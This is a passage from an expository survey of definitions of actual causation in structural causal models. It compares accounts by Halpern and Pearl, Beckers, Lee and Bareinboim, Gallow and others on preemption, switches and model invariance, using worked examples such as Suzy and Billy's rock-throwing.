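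Beckers changes the story so that a trainee surgeon saves the victim while a supervising surgeon stands ready to operate. The structure is the same, and the trainee seems just as much a cause. But morality now requires the supervisor's intention to operate, so the three definitions imply that the trainee's operation did not cause the victim to survive. This is strong evidence against using moral norms to identify a backup, since whether something is a backup does not depend on whether it is morally wrong.

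### Requiring a cause to produce its effect

A different approach is to check whether an event produced the outcome through a chain of intermediate events. Under the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, an event is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning that some set of actual conditions that includes the event guarantees the outcome, but the other conditions in the set would not.

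One can apply the test one step at a time in a causal model. Suzy's throw guarantees that her rock hits, and the hit guarantees that the bottle shatters. Likewise, S = 1 guarantees C₁ = 1, which guarantees Y = 1. By this test alone, both the throw and the switch are causes.

In 2018, Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens added a second condition, that some alternative to the event would not have produced the same outcome. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers 2020) presents one of their earlier definitions as the NESS test combined with a requirement that the cause make a difference. *Productive Actual Causation* (Lee and Bareinboim 2026) shows the effect of the 2018 condition in the two test cases.

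It correctly excludes the switch as a cause, because S = 0 would also have produced the light, through C₂. But it also excludes Suzy's throw. If she does not throw, her rock does not hit (SH = 0). That and Billy's throw guarantee that his rock hits, which guarantees that the bottle shatters. Her not throwing would therefore also have produced the outcome.

Beckers's counterfactual NESS definition weakens the second condition to require only that the alternative not produce the outcome along any part of the same path. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle shatters through BH and not through SH alone, so her throw is a cause again. But the switch becomes a cause too, because S = 0 and S = 1 light the lamp by different paths.

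Production is not entirely separate from the kind of dependence Halpern uses. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* combines several notions of sufficiency with two notions of necessity to get twelve definitions, one of which is equivalent to Halpern's 2015 definition.

### Deleting a dependence

Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, starts from the question of what causal claims are useful for, rather than from intuitions about examples. He answers that they help people communicate and learn causal models. Someone unsure of a model should also consider simpler ones, in which some variables no longer influence others.

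We simplify a model by deleting the direct dependence of one variable, Y, on another, X. Y's equation then allows every value it could have given for at least one value of X. A deletion is permitted only if it leaves X no other route by which it could affect Y and preserves the dependences that hold in the actual case. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if, in some permitted simplification, the outcome might have been different without the event.

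In the bottle model, we can delete the dependence of BS on BH. The bottle still shatters if Suzy's rock hits, but may or may not shatter if her rock doesn't hit. Without her throw, the bottle might have survived, so her throw is a cause. For Billy, every permitted deletion cuts the only route from his throw to the bottle, so his throw is not a cause.

In the naive model, we can delete either throw from the equation for BS, and the other throw then counts as a cause. The definition therefore still needs the variables for the hits. It also counts the switch as a cause, which Lee and Bareinboim prove by deleting the dependence of Y on C₂.

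One of Beckers's examples shows that even a minor added variable can change what a definition counts as a cause. Only Billy throws, and his rock shatters the bottle. Nobody would say that Suzy's failure to throw caused this, and under Beckers's previous definition it did not. But if we add a variable SA for whether Suzy's aim is accurate, with SH = ST ∧ SA, her failure to throw becomes a cause under that definition, although SA only makes explicit that a rock must be on target to hit. Under the 2025 definition, it is not a cause in either model. Beckers would also rather leave SA out and let SH be either 0 or 1 when Suzy throws.

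### Lee and Bareinboim's combined definition

Kai-Zhan Lee and Elias Bareinboim combine dependence and production. Under their definition, X = x is a cause of an outcome if, for some alternative value x′, it meets three conditions:

- **Dependence:** The outcome changes if we set X to x′ and set some other variables to chosen values. These values may be contrary to fact, but we may choose only variables that would keep their actual values if X alone changed to x′. No smaller set of these variables could change the outcome.
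- **Production:** Some path leads from X to the outcome on which every intermediate variable changes its value and is itself a cause of the outcome. A direct path passes automatically.
- **Asymmetry:** If X had been x′, then X = x′ would not have met the first two conditions.

The restriction on which variables we may fix rules out the switch as a cause. Turning the switch changes both C₁ and C₂, so we may not fix either, and the light stays on.

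Billy's throw, by contrast, does not depend on Suzy's, so we may set BT to 0 when we test hers. If neither throws, the bottle survives. Her throw acts through SH, which changes when she doesn't throw and is itself a cause of the shattering. Asymmetry holds because switching from her not throwing to her throwing can never save the bottle. So Suzy's throw is a cause.

Billy's throw fails the production condition. To make the bottle depend on his throw, we have to stop Suzy's rock from hitting. But when we remove his throw, BH, the only intermediate variable on his path, still has its actual value of 0.

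Lee and Bareinboim compare the definitions on three cases. The last column concerns two throws that hit simultaneously.

| Definition | Is the switch a cause? | Is Suzy's throw a cause? | Is each simultaneous throw a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 and 2005 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2015 | yes | yes | only jointly |
| Beckers and Vennekens, 2018 | no | no | yes |
| counterfactual NESS | yes | yes | yes |
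| deleting a dependence, 2025 | yes | yes | yes |
| Lee and Bareinboim, 2026 | no | yes | yes |

Only the last row gives the expected answer in all three columns. The new definition also gives the expected answer for the loaded gun and Weslake's lamp without added variables. In the gun case, removing C's shot is enough to save the prisoner, so adding A's loading to the change is redundant. However, the definition counts the antidote as a cause in the three-variable model. Lee and Bareinboim attribute the intuition that it isn't a cause to normality, which they think one can add to any definition as a separate layer.

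Spohn's switch example still needs mechanism variables. Lee and Bareinboim analyse a circuit with the same equation, C = (¬S ∧ A) ∨ (S ∧ B), and find that the switch is not a cause. But if we apply their conditions to the disconnected source, A = 1 is a cause. With S set to 0, C depends on A, neither change alone turns C off, and the path from A to C is direct. If we add the mechanism variable D = ¬S ∧ A, the path from A runs through D. Removing A leaves D at its actual value of 0, so production fails and A is not a cause.

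### Can any definition reject switches and keep preemption?

Lee and Bareinboim argue that distinguishing preemption from switching is a matter of modelling, not of definition. Suppose Y = X ∨ (B ∧ ¬X), where X is the actual cause and B is a backup that acts only if X does not. When B = 1, this reduces to Y = X ∨ ¬X, which is also the equation for a switch when the model omits the two circuits. Any definition that denies that the switch is a cause must therefore also deny that X is a cause in this coarse model.

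The argument works only if B is part of the context. If B is a variable, the equation simplifies to Y = X ∨ B, as in the naive bottle model, and both X and B are causes under Lee and Bareinboim's own definition. If B is not a variable, Y is 1 whatever X is, and X is not a cause under the 2015 definition either.

Early preemption is a better example. If Billy throws exactly when Suzy does not, the equations are SH = ST, BT = ¬ST and BS = SH ∨ BT, which are the equations for the switch with different letters. Any definition that uses only the equations and values must therefore count both Suzy's throw and the switch as causes, or neither. The 2015 definition counts both, while Lee and Bareinboim's counts neither. Excluding Suzy's throw is a serious drawback, since hardly anyone would deny that Suzy broke the window.

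They suggest two remedies. One is to specify in the outcome variable whose throw broke the glass, so that Suzy's throw is a cause of "broken by Suzy". Halpern and Pearl rejected such a variable in the bottle example as close to cheating. The other borrows a legal doctrine, *novus actus interveniens*, under which a voluntary act by another person breaks the causal chain. The modeller marks Billy's decision as voluntary, disconnects it from Suzy's throw and holds it at its actual value. This gives the expected verdict, but it would not help if the backup were an automatic machine.

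Another option is to add a variable R for whether Billy is ready to throw, with BT = R ∧ ¬ST. Suzy's throw does not affect R, so we may set R to 0, and Lee and Bareinboim's algorithm then counts her throw as a cause. But these equations are the same as those for Gallow's tax vote and falling boulder. So the algorithm must also count the boulder as a cause of the hiker's survival when the model has a variable for whether another rock falls. Lee and Bareinboim find that the boulder is not a cause in a smaller model, with variables only for the boulder, the hiker's ducking and his survival.

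The railway switch example shows the same sensitivity. Let F be 1 if the engineer flips the switch, L be 1 if the left track is clear, and R now be 1 if the right track is clear. All three are actually 1.

| Track variables in the model | The train arrives if | Is the flip a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| none | always | no |
| L | F ∨ L | yes |
| L and R | (F ∧ R) ∨ (¬F ∧ L) | no |

With only L in the model, the flip would make a difference if the left track were blocked. With both variables, leaving the switch alone would also make a difference if the right track were blocked, so asymmetry fails. The verdict changes twice, even though each model is a conservative extension of the one before it.

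Lee and Bareinboim prove a limit on such changes. Suppose a candidate cause has only two values, and its alternative value would also bring about the outcome and pass the dependence test. The candidate then remains a non-cause in every conservative extension where it still appears directly in the equation for the outcome. This prevents Halpern's endless alternation without any assumption about normality. But mechanism variables often replace the candidate in that equation, as SH replaces ST, and Lee and Bareinboim leave open whether verdicts are stable in general.

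Adding variables also makes causes harder to compute. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, which adopts the 2015 definition partly because it is easier to check, reports that finding every cause is practical in random models with up to 15 variables. Lee and Bareinboim's algorithm usually took less than a second with 20 variables when no variable depended directly on more than three others. The ranch example already has nine variables once we add its rules.

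### Three policies for a file server

Lee and Bareinboim point out that a modeller can also record the mechanism in the values of the outcome. In their example, Alice and Bob each send a file to a server, and Alice's arrives first. If only one of them sends a file, the server keeps it. If both do, the result depends on the server's policy:

| Policy | What the server keeps | Causes of that result |
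|---|---|---|
| lock | Alice's file | Alice's request |
| overwrite | Bob's file | Bob's request |
| merge | both files | both requests |

The ordinary but-for test is enough to identify the cause in each row. Under the lock policy, for example, the server would have kept Bob's file if Alice had sent nothing, but it would still have kept Alice's if Bob had sent nothing. These outcome values also avoid the charge of cheating, because anyone can check them by opening the stored file, without first deciding what caused it.

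If we ask only why the server has some file, all three policies give the same equation, E = X₁ ∨ X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are the two requests. Lee and Bareinboim count both requests as causes under every policy. This is odd for the lock policy, because the server refused Bob's file. Adding a variable for whether the server accepts Bob's file, V = X₂ ∧ ¬X₁, with E = X₁ ∨ V, would remove his request from the causes. So a more detailed outcome can't always replace a mechanism variable, because using one changes the question.

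Lee and Bareinboim also reply to the objection that a detailed outcome makes every small influence a cause. They think the question determines how much detail to include. "Why did the bottle shatter?" contrasts shattering with not shattering, so the model should ignore how it shattered. In an appendix on individuating events, they treat the detail of causes the same way. If the model records the angle at which someone struck a match, the angle may count as a cause of the exact fire. A modeller who asks only why there was a fire should leave the angle out.

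This is a sensible answer to the objection, but it weakens the first remedy for early preemption. Someone who asks why the window broke is not asking who broke it, so by Lee and Bareinboim's own standard the outcome should have only two values. With only two values, Suzy's throw is not a cause under their definition.

### Choosing formulas instead of variables

In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Rafael Pass replace the set of variables held fixed with a statement. A is a cause of B if there is a true statement C, taken from a permitted set, such that B would be false if A were false and C were still true. As before, A must contain nothing unnecessary. The definition applies to any framework that defines what would have happened otherwise, including the philosophers' "closest possible worlds", which need not come from structural equations.

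If the permitted statements only list the values of variables, the definition agrees with the 2015 one in causal models. For Suzy's throw, C is the statement that Billy's rock does not hit. But if we also permit the statement "Suzy's rock does not hit or Billy's rock does not hit", Billy's throw becomes a cause under Halpern and Pass's rule for such statements. This is because the statement is true, as Billy's rock does not hit, and it remains true in a situation where Billy does not throw, neither rock hits, and the bottle survives.

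The modeller must now choose which statements to permit as well as the vocabulary for expressing them. If the vocabulary has no terms for the two hits, no statement about who throws and whether the bottle shatters can distinguish between the children.

With possible worlds, the verdict also depends on which worlds count as closest. If Suzy does not throw either in the closest world where Billy does not throw, then Billy's throw is a cause of the shattering. We can prevent this by adding the actual context to the statement we hold fixed.

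Halpern and Pass see an advantage in this flexibility. Bob is in a room with a bomb that he could defuse by entering a 100-digit code. He runs away and the bomb explodes. Under the 2015 definition, running away is a cause, because entering the right code is one of his alternatives. If we instead use closest worlds and permit only simple lists of values as statements, running away is a cause only if Bob would have entered the right code had he stayed, for example because he knew it. That seems more reasonable for a code nobody could guess. For a one-digit code, Halpern and Pass think the 2015 definition arguably gives the better answer, since Bob could have tried all ten digits.

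## 2018 to 2023: theories built so that minor variables make no difference

Lee and Bareinboim left open whether, in general, their definition gives the same verdicts when a modeller adds variables. Gallow had already required this stability in a 2018 draft, which became *A Model-Invariant Theory of Causation* (2021). An event that counts as a cause in one correct model must still count as one after we add or remove an inessential variable, and the same goes for non-causes.

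Gallow calls this requirement model invariance. Part of its appeal is practical. Many correct models can contain the same two events, and under an invariant theory, any one of them is enough to determine whether one event caused the other. Without invariance, we would have to check every correct model, either to rule out a cause if a single model could establish one, or to confirm a cause if all the models had to agree.

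### What makes a variable inessential

Suppose a match lights if someone strikes it and there is oxygen in the room, so L = S ∧ O. Nothing else in the model affects O, so we can remove it by writing its actual value into the equation. If oxygen is present, this leaves L = S. If oxygen is absent, L is always 0, which wrongly implies that striking a match never matters. Gallow counts a variable like O as inessential if, after we remove it, every equation can still produce every value of the variable it determines. O is therefore inessential when oxygen is present but not when it is absent.

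We remove a variable that does depend on others by substituting its equation wherever the variable appears. It is inessential if it meets three conditions:

- Exactly one variable directly affects it.
- It directly affects at most one variable, which does not also depend directly on the variable that affects it.
- After we remove it, every equation can still produce every value.

The current in a wire between a light switch and a lamp is a typical example. Gallow calls a variable interpolated if it meets the first two conditions.

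### Verdicts that change

The tax vote shows that the Halpern-Pearl definitions are not invariant. As before, A and C are the donors' payments to Tammy and Sammy, B and D are Tammy's and Sammy's yes votes, and E is the bill passing. The table shows the results of applying the 2005 and 2015 definitions as we remove inessential variables one after another.

| Removed | Remaining equations | Did paying Sammy cause the bill to pass? |
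|---|---|---|
| nothing | B = A ∧ ¬C, D = C, E = B ∨ D | yes |
| A | B = ¬C, D = C, E = B ∨ D | yes |
| A and B | D = C, E = ¬C ∨ D | no |

In the first two models, the payment counts as a cause because we can hold Tammy's vote at 0. The last model has no variable for Tammy's vote, so we can't hold it fixed. If the donors don't pay Sammy, the equation makes the bill pass whatever else we change. Gallow concludes that an invariant theory cannot explain preemption by holding the backup fixed, as almost every definition based on causal models does. Lewis's chains of dependence fail too, because they need the variable for Sammy's vote, which is also inessential.

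In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts* (2025), Andreas and Günther use the falling boulder example to show that a variable that feeds into a path from outside can have the same effect. In their model, the boulder coming loose (F) makes it roll toward the hiker (B = F) and makes him duck (D = F). Under the 2005 definition, F counts as a cause of his escaping injury only if we consider a world where the boulder rolls even though it never came loose. A normality ordering that respects the equations excludes that world, so F is not a cause.

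Andreas and Günther then add a variable F′ for a second boulder, which did not in fact come loose, with B = F ∨ F′. In a world where only the second boulder falls, the hiker doesn't duck and the boulder hits him. This world satisfies every equation and seems as normal as the actual one, so F becomes a cause. Yet F′ is inessential, because replacing it with 0 turns the equation back into B = F.

### From production to causation

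Gallow explains preemption by considering one equation at a time. If we remove Sammy's vote from the full tax model, the equation for the bill is E = B ∨ C. In the model as a whole, the bill would pass without the payment to Sammy, because B would become 1. But if we change C to 0 in this equation alone and leave B at its actual value of 0, E becomes 0. Gallow therefore says that E locally depends on C.

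Gallow's theory also distinguishes default from deviant values of variables. One event produces another if they are connected by a path of variables, each of which has a deviant value and locally depends on the one before. Paying Sammy, his voting yes and the bill passing are all deviations from defaults, so the payment produced the bill's passage. The boulder did not produce the hiker's survival, because staying alive is a default.

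Gallow thinks production is central to our concept of causation, since people rarely disagree about cases of production. But production is not invariant, because removing an inessential variable from a model can change what produces what. *How to Trace a Causal Process* (Gallow 2022) gives an example. Dalton disables a museum's alarm, so it stays silent when James breaks in and steals the jewels. A silent alarm is a default, which breaks the chain of deviations, so Dalton's act does not produce the theft. If we remove the inessential variable for the alarm, the theft depends directly on what Dalton did, and his act does produce it.

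An invariant theory must treat the two models alike, so Gallow weakens the requirements for production. Only the variables at the start and end of a path must have deviant values, while those in between may have default values. Paths that split and rejoin must meet a further condition, because an event may take away along one branch what it contributes along the other. A switch, for example, starts a current in one wire and stops it in another. The variables where the branches split and rejoin must therefore both have deviant values. In the 2018 draft, Gallow shows that without this condition the verdicts would again depend on inessential variables.

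A cause can also consist of several events, as long as none is superfluous. According to Andreas and Günther, each event in such a group counts as a cause under the published theory.

The draft contains a proof that the resulting relation is invariant. In the tax vote, paying Sammy is a cause in all three models in the table. In the last model, the payment leads to Sammy's vote, and the bill locally depends on that vote. The path splits at the payment and rejoins at the bill's passing, and both of these events are deviations. The boulder example has the same equations, but the boulder is never a cause of the hiker's survival, however many inessential variables we remove.

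The drawback of these verdicts is that nothing else causes the hiker to survive either, not even his own jump. Gallow therefore offers a hybrid, on which an event is also a cause if it passes the but-for test. The hybrid is invariant too, and it counts the jump, but not the boulder, as a cause of the hiker's survival.

But the hybrid counts too many omissions as causes. In an example from the philosopher Sarah McGrath, Bob promises to water Alice's plant but doesn't, and the plant dies. Another neighbour, Carlos, doesn't water it either, but he never promised to. If breaking a promise is a deviation, the stricter theory counts only Bob's failure to water the plant as a cause, as most people would, while the hybrid also counts Carlos's. Gallow leaves the choice between the two theories open, since invariance does not settle it.

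### The variables that changed the verdict

Gallow's requirement does not cover most of the mechanism variables in the standard cases. If it did, it would do much to answer the lawyer who objects to every model.

| Variable | Directly affected by | Directly affects | Inessential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sammy's vote | the payment to Sammy | the bill | yes |
| Suzy's rock in flight, when Billy blocks it | her throw | the window | yes |
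| SH, Suzy's rock hits | her throw | BH and the bottle | no |
| BH, Billy's rock hits | his throw and SH | the bottle | no |
| D in Spohn's switch (¬S ∧ A) | S and A | C | no |
| E in Spohn's switch (S ∧ B) | S and B | C | no |
| PN, the antidote neutralizes poison | the assassin's choice and the antidote | survival | no |

In the case of the blocked rock, Gallow's 2021 theory implies that Suzy's throw did not cause the window to stay intact, because an intact window is a default. This holds whether or not the model includes a variable for the rock's flight.

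BH is essential because two variables affect it, Billy's throw and Suzy's hit. It remains essential even if we remove other variables first. If we replace Billy's throw with its actual value, BH = ¬SH, but SH also affects the bottle directly. Substituting for BH would leave BS = SH ∨ ¬SH, which is always 1.

So under the 2021 theory, whether Billy's throw counts as a cause depends on the model. In the naive model, the two throws form a joint cause, as under the 2015 definition, and each counts as a cause. When SH and BH are included, Suzy's throw is enough by itself, and Billy's does not count as a cause.

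Gallow would see no problem here, because invariance applies only to correct models. Removing both legislators' votes from the tax model leaves E = A ∨ C, which has the same form as the naive model of the bottle. Gallow rejects this reduced tax model because it represents the two payments as affecting the outcome along separate paths, although paying Sammy also keeps Tammy from voting yes. By the same standard, the naive model of the bottle is incorrect, even though it gives the right result for every intervention on the throws.

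This standard is more demanding than Hitchcock's two basic conditions, and someone who has only the naive model cannot apply it, because we must already know about the mechanism to know that the paths meet. Gallow also argues that the simple tax model must be wrong because it is symmetric between the two payments and only one was a cause. That argument uses the causal verdict to judge the model, so we can't then use the model to check the verdict.

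In Spohn's case, D depends on both the switch S and the disconnected source A. We cannot remove S, because fixing S at 1 would make D = ¬S ∧ A always 0. The defaults determine whether adding D and E changes A's status as a cause. Suppose S = 1 means that someone turned the switch, and that this is a deviation. Then, as under the 2015 definition, A and S are a joint cause in the simple model, so A counts as a cause, but once we add D and E, S is a cause by itself and A no longer counts as one. If neither position of the switch is a default, A is not a cause in either model.

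The requirement does not prevent Halpern's endless alternation either. X₁ is essential because removing it from M₁ leaves B always equal to 1, and Y₁ is essential because X₁ also affects B directly. If all the actual values are deviations, the 2021 theory's verdict on A alternates just as the 2005 definition's does. In M₁, B changes only if we change A and X₁ together, so A is a cause. In M₂, changing X₁ alone in the equation for B is enough, so A is not a cause. In M₃, A must be changed again, now together with X₂, so A is a cause again.

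### Fozzie, Kermit and the burning money

By 2022 Gallow had decided that invariance was too strong even for interpolated variables. The argument uses two games with Muppets.

In the first game, Fozzie Bear and Crazy Harry each have a switch that points left or right. If the switches match, they win a million dollars; otherwise, the money burns. The switches start out mismatched. Fozzie flips his to win the money, but Harry wants it to burn, so he flips his too, and it burns. If F and H represent whether Fozzie and Harry flip their switches, then H = F, and the money burns exactly when F and H are equal. It seems wrong to say that Fozzie's flip caused the money to burn, since it would also have burned if neither had flipped.

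In the other game, Kermit and Miss Piggy can each activate a bomb. One active bomb burns the money, but two cause a power surge and neither explodes. Kermit activates his, and Miss Piggy, who would have activated hers if he hadn't, does nothing. F is Kermit's flip, H is whether his bomb is active, and P is whether hers is. The equations are H = F and P = ¬F, and the money burns if exactly one of H and P is 1. This is ordinary preemption, and Kermit caused the money to burn.

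P is inessential. If we remove it, the money burns exactly when F and H are equal, as in the first game. The defaults also match, because doing nothing, an inactive bomb and unburned money are all defaults. An invariant theory must therefore count either both flips as causes or neither, and the 2021 theory counts both.

Gallow argues that our judgments do not merely reflect the fact that Kermit meant to burn the money and Fozzie did not, because they stay the same when the intentions are switched. If Kermit had wrongly believed that his switch would disarm the bomb, he would still have caused the fire, by accident. If Fozzie had wanted the fire and misunderstood the rules, his flip would still have achieved nothing. Gallow found no other way to explain the difference and gave up the principle.

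### Rules for tracing a process

The replacement is a set of rules for tracing the effects of an event through a model:

1. Decide whether the process includes a variable only after deciding about the variables that affect it.
2. To see whether the process reaches a variable, change all the variables that directly affect it and are already in the process, and leave the others at their actual values. The process reaches the variable only if its value changes.
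3. Include every deviation that the process can reach. Default values are optional.
4. After including a default value, include everything the process can reach from there until its branches have come back together.

Rule 2 excludes Fozzie. His flip leads to Harry's flip, which is a deviation, so rule 3 requires us to include Harry's flip. A process that reaches the fire must then contain both flips, and if we change both, the money still burns. For Kermit, we may leave out Miss Piggy's bomb because it stays inactive, which is a default. The process then runs from Kermit's flip to his bomb to the fire.

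Gallow replaces the boulder with a tornado that sends Aunt Em to the storm cellar and destroys her house. She survives if she is in the cellar or the house stands. The destruction of the house is a deviation, so we have to include it. If she were not in the cellar and the house were intact, she would still survive, so the tornado did not cause her to survive.

These rules do not require causes and effects to be deviations, and anything that passes the but-for test starts a process that reaches the outcome. The theory can therefore count prevention as causation, even when there is a backup. Suppose Brynn would have cut the museum's power if Dalton had not disabled the alarm. According to the theory, Dalton's act still caused the alarm to stay silent, because Brynn's inaction is a default that we may leave out. The theory also implies that if an event caused an outcome, its absence would not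 have caused the same outcome, a principle close to Lee and Bareinboim's condition of asymmetry.

### A guarantee in one direction

Under the tracing rules, adding an interpolated variable never turns a cause into a non-cause. If a process ran directly from one variable to another, it can also run through a new variable placed between them, which passes the change on. Rule 4 doesn't alter this even if the new variable has a default value, because the process can go to only one variable next.

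However, adding such a variable can reveal a new cause. Kermit's flip counts as a cause only when the model includes the variable for Miss Piggy's bomb. Adding an inessential variable that nothing else in the model affects, such as the oxygen, doesn't turn a cause into a non-cause or a non-cause into a cause.

This is the reverse of Halpern's stability result, which guarantees that non-causes remain non-causes when the model is extended, but not that causes remain causes. Halpern's result applies to every conservative extension that satisfies his assumptions, while Gallow's applies only to variables added along a single link or at the edge of the model.

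The abstract of the 2022 paper states the guarantee for additional variables in general. The bottle is a counterexample to this broader guarantee if we accept the naive model. In that model, the two throws together are a cause of the shattering under the rules. After we add SH and BH, Suzy's throw is a cause by itself, so the pair is no longer a cause and Billy's throw is no longer part of one. To keep the broader guarantee, Gallow would again have to say that the naive model was never correct.

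### Objections to the 2021 theory

Andreas and Günther call Gallow's 2021 theory perhaps the most elaborate of its kind and grant that it avoids the difficulty other definitions have with the boulder example. They compare it with their own "epochetic" analysis, which starts from a model that leaves open whether the cause and the effect occurred, and then requires the cause to lead to the effect along an active path.

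One objection is that the theory does not fit its own motivation. Gallow says that a cause passes its deviation on to its effect in an uninterrupted process, but the theory allows default values in between, as with the silent alarm. Andreas and Günther suspect that Gallow accepts these gaps to get the right verdicts. The 2018 draft gives another reason, that the gaps appear and disappear as we add and remove inessential variables, so an invariant theory must allow them. But this reason is less persuasive now that Gallow has given up full invariance.

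They also object that the theory does not count ordinary prevention as causation, because the prevented event's absence is a default. They suggest making defaults depend on what we would expect if we did not know whether the cause occurred. If a killer is on the way, we would expect death, so survival is the deviation. Gallow's 2022 theory already counts prevention as causation in a different way, by allowing default values to be effects.

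Their objection about switches is harder to answer. If the engineer's flip of the railway switch is a deviation, the 2021 theory implies that the flip caused the train to arrive. If it is not a deviation, the theory implies that the flip did not even cause the train to take the right-hand track.

The 2022 theory avoids the second result, because a default value can now be a cause, but it still yields the first. If the flip is a deviation, we may leave out the fact that no train runs on the left-hand track, and the process goes from the flip to the right-hand track to the arrival.

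Adding a variable for the position of the switch removes the problem for both theories. The flip changes the position, and the position determines which track the train takes. Neither position is a default. The path now splits at a variable without a deviant value, which the 2021 theory does not allow. Rule 4 of the 2022 theory requires us to include both tracks, and changing both does not change whether the train arrives. The flip still causes the train to take the right-hand track but no longer causes it to arrive.

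The position of a switch that someone has just flipped seems a very minor variable and a natural one to add, yet adding it removes a causal claim. This does not contradict Gallow's proof, because the position affects two tracks and so is not interpolated.

The same remedy does not work for every switch. In another of Andreas and Günther's examples, Paula normally crosses the mountains through a tunnel, but the tunnel is closed, so she drives over the pass. The closure caused her to take the pass, but not to cross the mountains. Here the closure is itself a deviation, so the 2021 theory counts it as a cause of her crossing. The 2022 theory gives the right answer only if Paula's not using the tunnel counts as a deviation from her normal route. If it is just something that did not happen, we may leave it out, and the closure is then a cause of her crossing.

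## From 2007 to the present: which models count, and whether causation is relative to them

If flipping a railway switch is a deviation, then under Gallow's rules for tracing a process, the flip is a cause of the train's arrival in one model but not in a model that also includes the position of the switch. Anyone who wants to say whether the flip caused the arrival, and not just whether it did so relative to a model, has to decide which models count.

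According to McDonald's *Causal Models and Causal Relativism*, a theory of actual causation needs a method for finding causes within one model, such as the 2005 definition, and a standard for which models are apt, meaning fit for deciding what caused what in a given situation. It must also specify whether an event has to count as a cause in every apt model or whether one is enough. Most philosophers who use causal models require only one, while Hall's 2007 theory requires all of them. Halpern and Hitchcock treat whether an event is a cause as relative to a model.

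### One apt model or every apt model

The bottle shows what is at stake. The table applies the 2005 definition to four models of the same two throws.

| Variables in the model | Is Suzy's throw a cause? | Is Billy's throw a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| ST, BS | no | not in the model |
| BT, BS | not in the model | no |
| ST, BT, BS | yes | yes |
| ST, BT, SH, BH, BS | yes | no |

All four models have the right values and give the right result for every intervention they can represent. In the first, Billy's throw belongs to the context, so the bottle shatters whether or not Suzy throws. The second treats Suzy's throw the same way.

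Suppose that all four models are apt. If an event only has to be a cause in one model, Suzy and Billy both caused the bottle to shatter. If it has to be a cause in every model that contains it, neither of them did. To get the expected answer, someone who requires only one model must disqualify the naive model in the third row. Someone who requires all of them can keep the naive model but must disqualify the first model, which leaves out Billy.

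McDonald therefore regards the choice between "one" and "all" as a convention, which determines only the kind of mistake that the standard of aptness must prevent. Either kind is hard to prevent, because almost any cause with a backup has an accurate model that omits the backup, and many needless precautions, like the antidote, have an accurate model in which they are causes.

In *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, McDonald calls the verdict within one model local and the verdict of the whole theory global. If only the global verdict determines what caused what, a change in a local verdict when a modeller adds a variable need not worry us. But this is reassuring only if we have a standard for which models are apt. In Halpern's endless sequence of models, the verdict on whether A is a cause keeps alternating. If every model in the sequence is apt, A is a cause if it only has to be one in a single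 apt model, but not if it has to be one in all of them.

Halpern and Hitchcock instead ask modellers to defend their models, as a lawyer would have to defend a model on which faulty brakes caused an accident. They accept that verdicts are partly subjective but say this does not make causation as a whole subjective, because the equations remain objective. They suspect that philosophers resist the conclusion partly because philosophers treat actual causation as the whole subject, whereas Pearl treated it as a specialised topic within a much larger one.

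### Rules for variables

Three rules for variables have general support, and McDonald calls them exclusivity, exhaustivity and distinctness. Exclusivity requires that a variable never have two values at once. Exhaustivity requires that its values cover all the alternatives, so that it always has one. Distinctness requires that different variables stand for things that are not connected by logic or meaning, or as part and whole.

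The single variable H for which rock hits the bottle breaks the first two rules, because both might hit or neither might.

Halpern and Hitchcock illustrate the third rule with a case from Lewis. Martha says "hello" loudly. If she had not said "hello", she could not have said it loudly, so saying it passes the but-for test as a cause of saying it loudly, but the dependence is purely logical. A modeller with one variable for saying "hello" and another for saying it loudly would need to be able to set the first to 0 and the second to 1, which makes no sense. A single variable with values for silence, a quiet "hello" and a loud one avoids the problem. Woodward's closely related requirement, independent fixability, is that every combination of values of different variables must be possible.

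Some bad choices of variables become apparent only when we write down the equations. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a careless camper who will visit a forest in June unless there is a fire in May. If he goes, his campfire will burn the forest down. If a single variable records whether there is no fire, a fire in May or a fire in June, then whether he goes camping depends on that variable, and the variable depends on whether he goes. The equations form a loop and imply that starting a fire in June would make him go camping at the start of that month. Separate variables for May and June remove the loop. A variable with the same three values did no harm in the April rain story because that model contained nothing that depended on a May fire and affected a June one.

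Halpern and Hitchcock reject the first model because it makes misleading predictions about interventions. As with the stuck door, they don't try to settle whether a delayed fire is the same fire.

Blanchard and Schaffer add that the values must stand for intrinsic properties, which a thing has in itself. Otherwise, a modeller could give someone alive today the property of being such that Socrates died in Athens in 399 BC, and the recipe would count this as a cause of Plato's grief. McDonald thinks this rule is too strong. Becoming a widow is not an intrinsic property of Socrates's wife Xanthippe, but it could make her sad, even if she had little love for him.

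None of these rules disqualifies the naive model of the bottle. Suzy's throw, Billy's throw and the shattering are logically distinct, and each variable's two values are mutually exclusive and exhaustive. Those who require only one apt model therefore need a further principle, such as McDonald's Evident Mediation, which requires the model to include BH.

### Hall's substitution

The model that Hall called "plainly silly" poses a similar threat. Hall replaces A with X, which is 1 if the context would make A and D agree. D then becomes a cause of B, although it has nothing to do with B. Hall adds that the result "doesn't look any less silly" if we insist that causal claims are relative to a model. The result would be worse if causation required only one apt model and this model counted as apt, because D would then be a cause of B without qualification.

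We can check whether the new model is accurate by comparing its equation for B, which sets B to 1 exactly when X = D, with the original equation, B = A.

| Situation | A | D | X | B, from A | B, from X and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actual context | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A context that makes only A 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A context that makes only D 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A context that makes both 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
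| The actual context, with D forced to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The models agree in every context, so nobody could tell them apart just by watching. They disagree in the last row. In Hall's situation, forcing D to 0 leaves A at 1, so B stays at 1. The model with X falsely implies that B would change, so we can reject it as inaccurate without any special rule about variables.

In Halpern's story about the pollsters who never ask Betty, the same model is accurate. If David had reported that Edward prefers the Republicans, the pollsters would have recorded Betty as a Republican too.

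Hall and Halpern can both be right because their verdicts concern different systems, so the example does not show that causation within one system can depend on the modeller's vocabulary. The naive model of the bottle is a harder case because all its predictions about interventions are true.

### Accurate against which background?

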